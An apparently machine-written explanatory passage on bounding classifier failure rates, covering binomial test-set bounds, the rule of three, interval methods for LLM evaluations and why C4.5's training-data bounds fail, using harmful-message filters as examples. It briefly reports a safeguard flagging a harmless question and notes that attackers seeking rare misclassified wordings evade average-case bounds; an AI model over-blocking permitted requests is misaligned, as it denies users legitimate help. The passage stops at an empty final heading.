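# How far error measured on training data can bound a classifier's failure rate on new data

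## What does it mean to bound a classifier's failure rate?

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. A bound on its failure rate is an upper limit, computed from a finite set of labelled examples, on how often it will be wrong about new ones. People who deploy classifiers want such a limit because the error rate on the examples they have is only an estimate and may be too low. Since Clopper and Pearson's work of 1934, statisticians have been able to compute a limit from fresh examples. Computing one from the training examples is harder, and researchers have worked on it since at least the 1970s.

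A filter that flags harmful messages is one example of a classifier. Companies place such filters in front of language models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one, free to download, that reads a user's message before the model does and classifies it as safe or unsafe. A model's release can depend on how well such safeguards work. Anthropic, an AI company, has delayed the general release of some of its most advanced models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A filter can fail in two ways, by letting a harmful message through or by flagging a harmless one.

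### True error and empirical error

Suppose that messages reach the filter from some source, and write D for the probability distribution behind them. D fixes how likely each message is to arrive and how likely it is to carry the label "harmful" or "harmless". The filter's true error, or failure rate, is the probability that it errs on a new message from D. For a classifier c, a message x and its label y:

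true error of c = Pr[c(x) ≠ y], where (x, y) comes from D

A classifier's empirical error is the fraction of a particular sample that it gets wrong. If the filter misclassifies k of m labelled messages, its empirical error is k/m.

Anyone with labelled messages can calculate a filter's empirical error, but nobody can observe its true error because, as Langford (2005) points out in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, the distribution D is unknown. Even if a company labelled every message it received last year, it would have only a sample of what users might send. Roughgarden and Valiant (2024), whose lecture notes *Generalization* use a spam filter as their example, add that nobody knows the correct label of every possible message either. A sample can also be misleading. A filter with a true error of 2% has about a 13% chance of classifying 100 messages in a row correctly,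 which would give an empirical error of zero.

Both definitions count disagreements with the label, whoever supplied it. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews its filter's remaining failures on public benchmarks and concludes that most of the apparent missed harms were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. A bound computed from such labels would limit how often the filter disagrees with the labellers, which is not quite the same as how often it lets harm through.

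Some assumption has to connect the sample to D, and the usual one is that the examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). This means that every example comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. Identical distribution fails if the sample comes from last year's users and this year's users write differently, which is a case of distribution shift. Independence fails when one user sends forty rewordings of a single request. A filter that misses the first will probably miss most of the others, so the forty errors provide little more information than one. Langford calls i.i.d. sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and his example, forecasting rain, satisfies it only roughly, and only for days that are far apart.

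Data that are good for training a classifier can be poor for bounding its failure rate. For each harmful subcategory in its corpus, the HaloGuard team generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary, so that the filter would learn to recognise intent instead of keywords. But these matched pairs are not independent draws from what users send, so the filter's error rate on them does not bound its error rate on real traffic without some further argument.

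### What a certificate promises

Nearly all the bounds in this field have the same form. The user picks a small number δ, say 5%, before seeing the data. A procedure then takes the sample and δ and returns a number B, with this guarantee:

with confidence 1−δ over the draw of the sample, true error of c ≤ B

The number B and its confidence level together form a certificate. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 test examples. The binomial distribution, which governs the number of heads in a series of coin flips, then puts the true error between 30% and 47% at 90% confidence. No such procedure can give a useful bound with a δ of zero because, as Roughgarden and Valiant note, there is always some chance of a totally uninformative sample, consisting, for example, of the same message repeated.

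The phrase "over the draw of the sample" means that the guarantee describes how often the calculation gives a correct limit across many possible samples. If a thousand companies used the same filter, and each drew its own sample of messages and ran the same calculation with δ at 5%, on average at least 950 of them would get a limit at or above the filter's true error. The others would get a limit that is too low because their samples happened to contain too few errors. A company could not tell from its own sample which group it was in. In Langford's example, he remarks that the true error might in fact be 50%. A sample with 38 errors or fewer would then turn up about once in a hundred draws, and the upper limit of 47% for that sample would be wrong.

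A confidence of 95% does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular filter's true error is under the limit on its certificate. The true error is a fixed number, and it is either under the limit or not. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call this confusion of confidence with probability the "fundamental confidence fallacy". They illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure, which can be adapted to filters. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 20, they announce that the filter's true error is 0%; otherwise, they announce that it is at most 100%. This procedure is right at least 95% of the time for every filter, so it has 95% confidence by the definition above. Yet an announcement of 0% gives no reason to believe that the filter's true error is 0%.

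The binomial calculation is far more sensible than the die, but its guarantee follows the same logic. To get a probability for one particular filter, a statistician has to add an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before anyone looked at the data. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes this point. It also stresses that the 95% is how often such intervals are right if every assumption behind them is correct, a condition people tend to forget. For the filter, the main assumption is i.i.d. sampling.

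Experts misread confidence intervals about as readily as students. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys of how people with some statistical training read such results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised that all six were false. Experience made practically no difference. The test was severe, since one of the false statements was that we can be 95% confident that the true mean lies between the two limits, which is close to how some advocates of confidence intervals explain them. Even so, a manager who reads "at most 1% error, with 95% confidence" will very likely take it to mean a 95% chance that the filter is fine.

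The guarantee supports a policy of acting as if each stated limit were true. Jerzy Neyman, who devised the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, thought of them as this kind of rule for action. Over many uses, the rule will be wrong at most a fraction δ of the time. If δ is 5%, an auditor who reads every certificate the procedure produces will on average find at most 5% of them false. This assurance does not extend to an auditor who sees only the most favorable certificates, because samples with unusually few errors are overrepresented among them.

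### Vacuous and tight bounds

The die also shows that a bound can be valid but worthless. A bound of 100% is vacuous because it holds for every classifier and requires no data. For some purposes, a bound below 100% is also useless. If harmful and harmless messages are equally common, a coin flip errs half the time, so a bound of 60% on a filter's failure rate gives no reason to prefer the filter to the coin.

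A tight bound lies close to the true error. For the 38 errors in 100, Langford compares the exact calculation, which gives a range of 30% to 47%, with a well-known shortcut formula, which gives 26% to 50%. Both ranges are valid for the same sample and confidence, but the shortcut's is wider because it discards some of the information. Tightness can also refer to the procedure as a whole. Langford calls the exact calculation on a test set "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for any classifier whose true error is large enough, the bound fails on a share δ of samples, which is the full failure rate the user agreed to tolerate. He describes many bounds from training data as extremely loose.

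### Average, subgroup and worst case

True error is an average over everything D can produce, so it can hide the failures that matter most. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version of the filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* flagged 4.3% of harmless messages and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its true error would be 6.9% if half of all messages were harmful, and about 4.4% if one in a hundred were, which is probably closer to ordinary traffic. With one harmful message in a hundred, a filter that never flags anything would have a lower true error than HaloGuard, only 1%, even though it misses every harmful message.

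For this reason operators usually care about failure rates within a subgroup, above all the share of harmful messages that the filter misses. A certificate for the average does give some information about that share, but often very little:

miss rate among harmful messages ≤ true error ÷ share of messages that are harmful

If one message in a hundred is harmful, a guarantee that true error is at most 1% implies only that the miss rate is at most 100%. It is better to count misses among harmful messages alone. If the whole sample is i.i.d., its harmful members are an i.i.d. sample of harmful messages, so the same calculation applies to them. But the sample size is then the number of harmful messages, which would be only about a hundred in ten thousand messages taken at random.

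Subgroups can be narrower still, such as harmless messages that sound harmful. *Exstill* (2026) compares several filters on PHTest, a collection of these messages. Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of them, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The larger Qwen3Guard model was within a point of Polyglot-DC2-Guard at detecting harm, yet raised more than twice as many false alarms on PHTest. This difference does not show up in the overall score for detecting harm, but a user whose work involves alarming vocabulary, such as a toxicologist, would notice it at once.

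The worst case, unlike the average, depends on whether there is any input on which the filter fails. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This rate includes correct catches, so it is not an error rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking the model "What is protein?" that same week set off the safeguards. The two reports are compatible, because a filter can have a low average failure rate and still fail reliably on one particular question.

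These statistical bounds limit the average failure rate and, given enough examples, the rates for subgroups, but they do not limit the worst case. If one message in a billion contains an unusual wording that the filter always misclassifies, that wording adds a billionth to the true error, and a sample of a million messages will almost certainly not include it. An attacker who searches for such wordings is not drawing messages from D, so the attacker's success rate can be close to 100% while the bound still holds.

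### Data to train on and data to measure with

Developers commonly divide their labelled data into three parts. They train the filter on the training set. They use the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as which of several trained versions to keep or how suspicious a message must look before the filter flags it. Once those choices are final, they count the filter's errors on the test set. The HaloGuard team split its 1,259,451 records this way, into training, evaluation and test sets.

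Examples count as held out only if they played no part in choosing the classifier, so a validation set that guided a choice no longer qualifies. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* requires the test data to be set aside during the whole training procedure, including the tuning of settings. On the training set, by contrast, "anything goes", according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

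An extreme case shows why the separation matters. A filter could store every training message with its label, repeat those labels on request, and pass everything else as harmless. If no message appears with two different labels, its training error (the empirical error on the data that shaped it) is zero, but it will miss every harmful message that wasn't in the training data. Roughgarden and Valiant show that for a filter fixed in advance, the empirical error averages out to the true error over many samples. Training removes that property because it selects a filter partly for having few errors on the same examples used to measure its error.

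The filter cannot learn from messages held back for testing, which Langford regards as the one serious drawback of testing on fresh examples. For some combinations of learning method and problem, he notes, adding the test examples to the training set would cut the true error from 50% to zero. The effect is surely smaller in most cases, but it matters wherever labeled examples are scarce, as confirmed examples of rare kinds of harm almost always are. Bounds computed from training data let every example be used both to train the filter and to bound its failure rate, but the bound has to be high enough to allow for all the other filters that training might have picked.

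## How does a test set bound the error rate?

If developers choose a filter before anyone draws the test messages, the bound doesn't have to account for other filters they might have chosen. Each fresh message is then a Bernoulli trial, like a flip of a biased coin, in which the filter errs with probability p, its true error rate. For a test of a given size, p alone determines the probability of each possible number of errors, whether the filter is a list of banned words or a neural network with billions of parameters.

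Langford describes the test as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner hands over a finished classifier before the verifier draws examples and computes the bound.

### From coin flips to a bound

When the m test messages are i.i.d., they are independent flips of the same coin, so the number of errors K follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[K = j] = C(m, j) · p^j · (1−p)^(m−j)

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m messages the filter gets wrong, and the other factors give the probability of each such pattern. Adding these terms from j = 0 to j = k gives the binomial tail, the probability of k errors or fewer:

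Tail(m, k, p) = Pr[K ≤ k]

This formula starts from a known true error and gives the odds of each count. A tester has the count and wants the true error. Clopper and Pearson's solution in 1934 was to consider every possible p and rule out those that would make so few errors too unlikely. The chosen δ determines what counts as too unlikely. The binomial bound is the largest value that survives:

B(k) = the largest p for which Tail(m, k, p) ≥ δ

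Suppose a filter makes two errors on 100 fresh messages, and δ is 5%. If its true error were 5%, it would have a 12% chance of making two errors or fewer. At 6% the chance would be 5.7%, and at 7% it would be 2.6%. The chance falls to 5% at a true error of about 6.2%, three times the empirical error, so the certificate is "at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence".

Since the tail shrinks steadily as p grows, a computer can find the crossing point by repeatedly halving an interval. Statistical software can also compute it directly from the Beta distribution. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use that formula to certify control software that a vendor supplies as a black box. They run the software in a simulator, count the runs that fail, and accept it only if the upper limit on its failure rate is below a threshold. They reset the simulator to a fresh random state for each run to keep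 the runs independent.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit, the smallest p that would produce k or more errors with probability at least δ. A two-sided interval can fail at either end, so its δ has to cover both. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100, δ is 10%, with 5% for each end. The upper limit of 47% therefore has 95% confidence on its own.

### Why the bound holds and how tight it is

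Langford argues for the bound largely with pictures of binomial curves. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) found this argument more intuitive than rigorous and wrote out a short formal proof in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*.

Suppose a filter has true error p. Each possible error count k gives a bound B(k), which increases with k. The certificate is false when B(k) is below p. Let κ be the largest count for which this happens. If there is no such count, the certificate is never false. Otherwise, it is false exactly when the test finds κ errors or fewer, which has probability Tail(m, κ, p). Since p is larger than B(κ), the largest error rate at which this tail is at least δ, the probability of a false certificate is less than δ. The argument holds for every p and every distribution D.

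The bound has the tightness Langford claims because no step in this proof replaces a probability with a rougher estimate. Suppose another rule gave a limit lower than B(k) for some error count k, and never gave a higher limit for fewer errors. For a filter whose true error lies between that limit and B(k), the rule would be wrong on every sample with k errors or fewer. Such samples have a probability above δ because the filter's true error is below B(k), so the rule would fail too often for that filter.

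The bound is not quite tight, because errors come in whole numbers. With 100 messages and a δ of 5%, the bound is 2.95% after a clean test and 4.66% after one error. A filter with a true error of 2% therefore never gets a false certificate. A filter with a true error of 3% gets one only when its test is clean, which happens 4.8% of the time. At a true error of 4%, a false certificate still requires a clean test, which happens only 1.7% of the time. Just above 4.66%, tests with one error also produce false certificates, and the chance of a false certificate jumps back to nearly 5%. The bound is somewhat more cautious than δ requires for most filters, especially when errors are few.

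### When the test finds no errors

After a clean test, the tail has only one term, (1−p)^m. Setting it equal to δ and solving for p gives

B(0) = 1 − δ^(1/m)

Since 1−p is never more than e^(−p), ln(1/δ)/m is also a valid limit, slightly higher but easier to calculate. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or 2.996, so the limit is about 3/m, known as the "rule of three". If a filter classifies 300 fresh messages without an error, its true error is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. For 30 messages, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and for 1,000 both give 0.30%.

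The rule is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit it to Hanley, a Canadian statistician, and suggest it for samples larger than 30. They recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

The three in the rule comes from a one-sided upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end, so its upper limit after a test with no errors is 1 − 0.025^(1/m), or roughly 3.7/m. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, uses the two-sided interval. The lower limit after such a test is zero anyway, so a tester who only wants an upper limit gains nothing from the wider interval.

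A limit of 3/m is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. For example, if a company tests a filter on 300 messages in each of ten equally common categories and finds no errors, the limit for each category is 1%. Averaging the ten limits also gives 1%, but the 3,000 error-free results together support an overall limit of 0.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that conservative limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends stating all the available knowledge as a probability distribution. This is reasonable for someone weighing costs and benefits, but it reintroduces the assumption about likely failure rates that a certificate avoids.

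### Looser formulas

Before computers were common, inverting the binomial tail was laborious, and theorists still often want a formula they can manipulate. The Chernoff bound provides one. For any positive number λ, the count K is at most k exactly when e^(−λK) is at least e^(−λk). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its average divided by t. Because the flips are independent, the average of e^(−λK) is a product of m identical factors, so

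Pr[K ≤ k] ≤ e^(λk) · (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))^m

This holds for every λ, and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives, whenever k/m is below p,

Pr[K ≤ k] ≤ e^(−m·KL(k/m ‖ p))

where KL(q ‖ p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)). This is the KL divergence between two coins, one with bias q and one with bias p. It is zero when the biases are equal and grows as they move apart. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ turns the inequality into a bound: with confidence 1−δ, the true error is at most the largest p for which KL(k/m ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m. After a clean test this gives 1 − δ^(1/m) again, so in that case the Chernoff form loses nothing.

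A second simplification removes the need to solve for p. Since KL(q ‖ p) is at least 2(p−q)², the true error also satisfies, with confidence 1−δ,

true error ≤ k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

This is the square-root form, or Hoeffding bound. For a two-sided interval, ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). In Langford's example, ln(2/0.1) is 3.00, and dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.12. The resulting range, 0.38 ± 0.12, is the wider of the two he compares.

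The three forms give these upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Test result | Exact binomial | Chernoff (KL) | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 errors in 100 | 46.7% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 2 errors in 10,000 | 0.063% | 0.077% | 1.24% |
| 0 errors in 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 1.22% |

With 38 errors in 100 test examples, the Chernoff and square-root limits are nearly equal, and both are about three and a half percentage points above the exact binomial limit. With 2 errors in 10,000, the Chernoff limit is about a fifth higher than the exact limit, while the square-root limit is twenty times the exact limit.

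The square-root form gives a wider margin than necessary here because the margin depends only on m and δ, however few errors the test finds. It has to be wide enough for a true error of 50%, where the empirical error varies most. The standard deviation of the empirical error is √(p(1−p)/m). For 10,000 messages, this is 0.5 percentage points if the true error p is 50%, but only 0.014 points if p is 0.02%. A count near zero is strong evidence that p is small, but the square-root margin does not take this into account. With the same share of errors, a tester would need about eight million messages to bring the square-root limit down to 0.063%.

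A hundred times as many error-free results make the exact binomial limit a hundred times smaller, but Hoeffding's square-root limit only ten times smaller. However, Hoeffding's bound also covers scores other than right and wrong, provided they stay within a fixed range. GS and colleagues use the exact binomial bound for failed runs and Hoeffding's for rewards.

### Why two standard deviations fail near zero

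The most familiar way to put error bars on a test result is to take the empirical error plus or minus about two standard errors:

k/m ± 1.96 · √((k/m)(1 − k/m) / m)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that for a fixed true error the binomial distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as the sample grows. When the expected number of errors is small, however, the binomial distribution is skewed, with most of its probability near zero. The formula also estimates the spread from the same count, so a sample that happens to contain too few errors produces a narrow interval as well as a low center.

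If a classifier makes no errors on the test set, both terms in the formula are zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A filter that errs on one message in 10,000 has a 37% chance of making no errors on a test of 10,000 messages, and the formula would then put its true error at exactly zero. The upper limit would therefore be too low on at least 37% of such tests, although the method is supposed to set it too low on only 2.5%.

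Langford compared the Gaussian and exact intervals on 13 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing learning algorithms. He trained a decision tree on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Some of the Gaussian intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and where the tree made no test errors, the interval had zero width. The exact intervals had neither fault. The widths in his comparison are less reliable, because his recipe as printed uses the spread of a single example without dividing by √m, which would make the Gaussian intervals far too wide. This slip does not affect the zero-width intervals, since zero divided by √m is still zero.

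Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with six learning algorithms on 16 UCI datasets. Their Gaussian intervals have the same problem with widths, but several of their classifiers made no test errors. On a mushroom dataset, four of the six made no errors on 4,062 test examples, giving a Gaussian interval of 0% to 0% and an exact upper limit of 0.09%. On a glass dataset, one classifier made no errors on 107 test examples, which again gave a Gaussian interval of 0% to 0%, but the exact upper limit was just over 3%.

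The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws many new samples from the test results and measures how much their averages vary. If the original results contain no errors, neither will any of the new samples, so the bootstrap interval can also have zero width, as *Scoring What Matters* points out.

### Error bars for language models

The same problem has returned in evaluations of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) observed that developers often compared models' scores without error bars. He recommended using the central limit theorem to calculate the standard error, then reporting an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. This method assumes that an evaluation has many questions and treats them as random draws from a much larger unseen pool.

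Many newer evaluations are small because expert questions are expensive to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give real examples of small tests for which some confidence intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range. One is a 20-question test in which a model spells out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter, and another is a 15-question mathematics competition. They also simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

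That shortfall looks mild because it is an average over accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If a model's true error rate is 2%, about 13% of 100-question tests will have no errors, and the usual method will then give a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues accept this method for evaluations with thousands of questions, but that is too generous when errors are rare, as the filter tested on 10,000 messages shows. The method's reliability depends on how many errors are expected in the test.

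Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval and consider the exact binomial interval too wide. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Wilson interval for testing AI agents that operate computers, where each task may get only a few attempts. The Wilson interval still approximates the binomial with a bell curve, but it calculates the spread separately for each candidate p, so it does not shrink to zero width when the test has no errors.

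The choice of interval method makes little difference when there are many errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that finds 264 of 300 relevant texts, so it misses 12%. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval for the miss rate is 15.7% by the usual formula and about 16.2% by both Wilson's formula and the exact method. The differences grow when there are few errors. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports 3 safety failures in 90 cases for one group of models and gives an exact interval of 0.69% to 9.43%. The usual formula gives an upper limit of 7.0% and a lower limit below zero.

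The case for the exact bound is stronger for a certificate than for error bars on a leaderboard. Wilson's method comes close to its stated confidence on average, but it can fall short for a particular true error. After a test with no errors, its one-sided 95% limit is about 2.7/m, slightly below the 3/m given by the rule of three. A classifier with a true error just above Wilson's limit would get a false certificate on 6.7% of samples instead of 5%. The exact method never exceeds its stated failure rate, and according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. However, exact intervals are wider, so they need a larger sample to reach the same width.

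The exact binomial upper limit on the error rate is only slightly higher than the limit from the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Its upper limit for k errors in m examples is identical to the exact binomial limit for k errors in m+1 examples. If the Bayesian method is applied to a test of 100 messages, the exact method needs one more correctly classified message to give the same limit.

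## Why does the same calculation fail on training data?

The binomial calculation needs only a sample size and a number of errors, so a developer can compute it on training data too. In the 1990s, people who built decision trees routinely did so. A decision tree classifies a message by applying a series of tests, such as whether the message contains a link. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which assigns a class. Pruning the tree means replacing one of its branches with a single leaf.

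A program that grows decision trees normally keeps adding questions until all the training examples at each leaf have the same label, or until no question can separate them. The resulting tree makes few or no training errors, but its lowest branches often fit chance patterns in the training data. Training errors alone can't identify these branches, because a branch never makes more training errors than the single leaf that would replace it. The program could compare errors on separate data, but that would leave fewer examples for growing the tree.

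### Two corrections to the training error

Quinlan (1986), in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, compared four ways of making trees easier for experts to understand without making them less accurate. The journal version appeared in 1987. One of the four, pessimistic error pruning, uses only the training data and adds half an error for every leaf. If a branch has L leaves and makes e training errors, then

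corrected errors of the branch = e + L/2

The method adds one half to the training errors of the single leaf that might replace the branch. It prunes the branch if this total is at most one standard error above the branch's corrected errors. For a branch with e′ corrected errors on n examples, the standard error is √(e′(n − e′)/n).

Statisticians add a half when they approximate the binomial distribution with a bell curve. In *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees*, Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro (1997) argue that using this correction to offset optimistic error rates has no theoretical justification. If a branch makes no training errors, adding half an error per leaf gives a count equal to half its number of leaves, which is a measure of its size. They add that half an error per leaf suits some problems and not others.

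Quinlan's later program C4.5, described in his 1993 book, uses the binomial bound instead. According to *Using Only the Training Set from Which the Tree was Built*, a summary of the book's method, C4.5 treats a leaf that misclassifies E of its N training cases as E events in N trials. It then uses the upper limit as the leaf's predicted error rate. The user sets a "confidence factor", which corresponds to δ and is 25% by default. A smaller confidence factor gives higher limits and usually more pruning.

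Suppose a branch has three leaves, which receive 6, 9 and 1 training cases and classify all of them correctly. A single leaf in place of the branch would misclassify one of the 16 cases. C4.5 multiplies each leaf's limit by its number of cases to predict how many errors the leaf would make on the same number of new cases:

| | Cases | Training errors | Upper limit | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
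| First leaf | 6 | 0 | 20.6% | 1.24 |
| Second leaf | 9 | 0 | 14.3% | 1.28 |
| Third leaf | 1 | 0 | 75.0% | 0.75 |
| All three leaves | 16 | 0 | | 3.27 |
| Single leaf instead | 16 | 1 | 15.7% | 2.51 |

C4.5 predicts fewer errors for the single leaf, so it prunes the branch, although this raises training errors from zero to one. The limits for the error-free leaves come from the formula for a clean test, 1 − 0.25^(1/N). The 15.7% is slightly below the exact binomial limit of 16.0% because C4.5 uses a bell-curve approximation, as *Pruning Decision Trees and Lists* (Frank, 2000) explains. The exact limit gives a prediction of 2.55 errors and leads to the same decision.

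Quinlan's earlier method would also prune this branch, because the three leaves have 1.5 corrected errors in total, the same as the single leaf. C4.5 predicts 0.75 errors for an error-free leaf with one case and never more than 1.39 for a larger one. In a tree without training errors, both methods therefore amount to a penalty for each leaf.

### The luckiest of a thousand guessers

The binomial bound assumes that the classifier was fixed before the examples were drawn. But C4.5 chooses each question because it separates the training examples well, and if a leaf still contains a mixture of classes, the program looks for another question to split it. When it can always find one, every leaf ends up with zero training errors, whatever its true error rate, so the zero is no evidence that the leaf will classify new examples correctly.

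Esposito and colleagues also find it hard to accept the cases at a leaf as a statistical sample, since the program built the tree to fit those cases as well as possible. They consider the binomial assumption even more questionable. Frank notes that Quinlan acknowledged the method was not statistically sound.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two classes, so that each has a true error of 50%. A developer tries all of them on the same 20 labelled examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Any particular guesser has only a 0.13% chance of making three errors or fewer:

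Pr[K ≤ 3] = (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140) / 2^20 = 0.0013

But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0013)^1000 ≈ 72%

For three errors on 20 training examples, the binomial upper limit on the failure rate is about 34% at 95% confidence. The developer would then certify a failure rate of at most 34% for a classifier that guesses and is wrong half the time. On 20 fresh examples, that classifier would make ten errors on average.

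Results less extreme than three errors can also mislead the developer. Any guesser with five errors or fewer gets a limit below 50%, so its certificate is false, because its true failure rate is 50%. For one guesser chosen in advance, this happens on 2.1% of samples, which is within the 5% the developer accepted. For the best of ten guessers, it happens on 19% of samples. For the best of 1,000, it happens on all but about one sample in a billion, so the certificate is almost always false despite its stated confidence of 95%.

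Each error count in this example is correct, and each guesser's errors are independent coin flips before the developer selects a winner. The calculation fails because the developer selects the winner for its low error count. If it had made three or four more errors, another guesser would have been chosen, so the winner's errors are no longer the result of 20 independent trials.

Growing a tree involves a similar selection, even though the program produces only one tree. With 20 yes-or-no features, a path of three questions could define any of 9,120 leaves. C4.5 chooses one question at a time, so it doesn't examine them all, but the training data determine which ones appear in the tree.

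### How well the rules pruned trees

A pruning method can be useful without giving valid bounds, and several researchers tested how useful Quinlan's methods were. *An Empirical Comparison of Pruning Methods for Decision Tree Induction* (Mingers, 1989) compared five methods on data from several domains. Three performed well, but Mingers warned that the other two, including pessimistic error pruning, could cause problems.

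However, the comparison was unfair. All five methods received the training data, but Mingers also gave the three successful ones a separate set of examples for pruning, which could explain their advantage. Mingers also used a non-standard version of one of the three, reduced-error pruning, which replaces a branch when doing so does not increase errors on the separate set.

Esposito and colleagues designed their comparison to remove this advantage. They randomly split each of 15 datasets into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Methods that needed a separate pruning set took it from the 70%, leaving 49% of the data for growing the tree, while Quinlan's two methods used the full 70% for both growing and pruning. They ran 3,375 experiments, using 25 random splits per dataset and nine variants of the pruning methods.

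Given the same total amount of data, methods that set some aside for pruning did no better overall than methods that used all of it for training. Pessimistic error pruning and C4.5's rule were among the four best-performing variants, and the two significantly improved accuracy on the same datasets. Most pruning methods improved accuracy or left it about the same. There was a lot of room for improvement on three medical datasets, where the unpruned trees made more errors than a classifier that always chose the most common class. The main exception was an artificial task of recognising digits on a faulty display, where almost all the methods that set data aside for pruning produced significantly less accurate trees.

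Holder, in *Intermediate Decision Trees*, tested C4.5 on 66 databases, with 50 random splits of each into two-thirds training and one-third test data. When he tuned C4.5's settings for the pruned tree, it had a significantly lower error than the full tree on 32 databases and a significantly higher error on 7. When he tuned them for the full tree, the counts were 27 and 10. Holder tuned the settings on the test examples, so the error rates are too optimistic, but the pruned tree did better on more databases even when the tuning favored the full tree.

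C4.5's rule often prunes too little. Esposito and colleagues also pruned each tree using the test set, to find the smallest subtree with the fewest test errors. The trees from C4.5's rule were typically larger than these reference trees. Reduced-error pruning tended to prune too much, as did two variants that chose the smallest tree within one standard error of the best. Pessimistic error pruning showed no clear tendency either way.

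Frank criticises this yardstick because a tree pruned to suit the test set will fit chance patterns in it. The reference trees are therefore too large, and a method that produces smaller ones may not be overpruning. This flaw doesn't undermine the result for C4.5, because its trees were larger than even these oversized references. Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995), in *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, pruned trees according to the number of bits needed to describe the tree and its errors. Frank reports that their method produced smaller trees than either of Quinlan's methods, with similar error rates.

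C4.5's formula leaves trees too large even though it is pessimistic. Quinlan described its estimate as far more pessimistic than his earlier one, but Esposito and colleagues concluded the opposite from their experiments. They point out that C4.5 applies the upper limit both to the branch and to the leaf that would replace it, so the two pessimistic estimates offset each other.

Suppose four training cases reach a node, two from each class, and the program can split on about 20 yes-or-no features that are coin flips unrelated to the class. Each feature has a one in eight chance of separating the two classes perfectly, so there is a 93% chance that at least one does. C4.5's rule predicts 2.0 errors for the two error-free leaves that a perfect split creates, and 3.0 for a single leaf with two errors in four cases. C4.5 therefore keeps the split, even though it is useless for classifying new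 examples.

Selection also explains why trees can keep growing as data accumulate. Frank describes experiments where training on a random part of the data produced much smaller pruned trees with little loss of accuracy. C4.5 prunes from the bottom up, so by the time it considers a large branch, it has already chosen the most favorable version of everything below. This makes the branch's predicted error too low, and deeper branches have had more chances for a lucky fit.

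Using a separate pruning set doesn't remove this problem, because choosing among many branches on the same set also favors branches that do well on it by chance. Frank added a test of statistical significance to reduced-error pruning and compared the two versions on 27 datasets. The test made the trees significantly smaller on 24 of them. Accuracy was significantly lower on five datasets and higher on one, but the differences were small. On a breast cancer dataset, the test cut the average tree from 49 nodes to 12 without reducing accuracy, which went from 68.8% to 69.3%.

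Schaffer (1993) argued in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* that there is no statistical reason to expect pruning to improve accuracy in general. He saw pruning as a preference for simple trees, and whether it helps depends on the problem. The digit-recognition results support him, since pruning lowers accuracy when the true pattern is complicated and the data are sparse. But his argument is about which tree to choose, and even on problems where simple trees are best, C4.5's limits would not be valid bounds on their error.

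### Choosing a tree and certifying it

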